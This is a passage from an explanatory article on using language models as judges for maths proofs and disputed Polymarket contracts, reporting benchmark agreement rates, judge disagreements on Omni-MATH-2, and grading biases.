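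Expert grading is also hard to expand. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading AI solutions was "kind of a painful, thankless task". First Proof (2026) held another two-day session in October at Carnegie Mellon University, where the best system solved nine of ten problems. This time wrong answers lost points, so AI systems had a reason to submit nothing rather than a bad proof that would waste an expert's time.

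### Language models as judges

Language models could do this work far more cheaply, and they might also rule on disputed bets. Wen and colleagues tested five of them on 259 disputed Polymarket contracts that UMA's token holders had already settled. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted:

| Model | Agreed with UMA's ruling | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
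| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

The models had instructions to use only information from before each vote. But they searched the web after the contracts had settled, so some may have seen the result. Wen and colleagues also don't report how often the answer was "No". If it was "No" 80 per cent of the time, a program that always answered "No" would have beaten two of the five models.

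Even without those problems, the test could only show how well the models predict UMA's rulings. Suppose UMA's voters got 90 of 100 disputes right. A judge that copied every ruling would agree with them 100 times and be wrong ten times, while a perfect judge would agree only 90 times. A model that agreed 90 times could have been right in anywhere from 80 to 100 disputes. Under this test, a model that followed Polymarket's own clarification and ruled "No" on the Ukraine minerals deal would be marked wrong.

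Consistency isn't enough either, since GPT-4o Search Preview repeated its answers more reliably than GPT-4o but agreed with UMA less often. The models were also poor at predicting from a contract's wording whether traders would dispute it. The best of the four tested was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

To find out whether a judge is correct, someone has to work out the right answers independently. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*. They cleaned up Omni-MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and gave five AI models the 4,181 problems in the new version, Omni-MATH-2, that had a clear, exact answer. Two language models then graded the answers: Omni-Judge, which came with the original set, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro moved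 up to first place. The two judges differed most on the hardest problems, where Omni-Judge scored one model 12 percentage points lower than GPT-5 mini did.

The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, about 8 per cent of the total. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases and set aside those caused by errors in the problems or the answer key. They found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4 per cent of the rest, mostly because it treated equal answers as different when they were written differently. That figure covers only disagreements, so it isn't Omni-Judge's overall error rate. The mathematicians didn't check the answers on which the judges agreed, and both judges could have made the same mistake on those.

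One of the cases they set aside shows how a judge can go wrong by following its instructions. The problem asked for every pair of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The answer key listed four pairs, with no number larger than 3. But 9 and 2 also work, because 9 × 2 − 1 is 17 and 9² + 2² is 85, which is five times 17. GPT-5 gave a correct general answer. GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it had been told to treat the key as correct, while Omni-Judge accepted it.

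Language models can also be biased graders. *QEDBench* (2026) found that they graded university-level proofs more generously than human experts did. In a pilot study, *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found that the scores they gave on some tasks changed when the grading was not blind.

An operator that uses a language model as its judge still chooses the model and writes its instructions, and either choice can change who wins. The operator could lock in both before anyone bets, by publishing or committing to them. A contract that runs for years would also need a fallback clause in case the developer withdrew the model.
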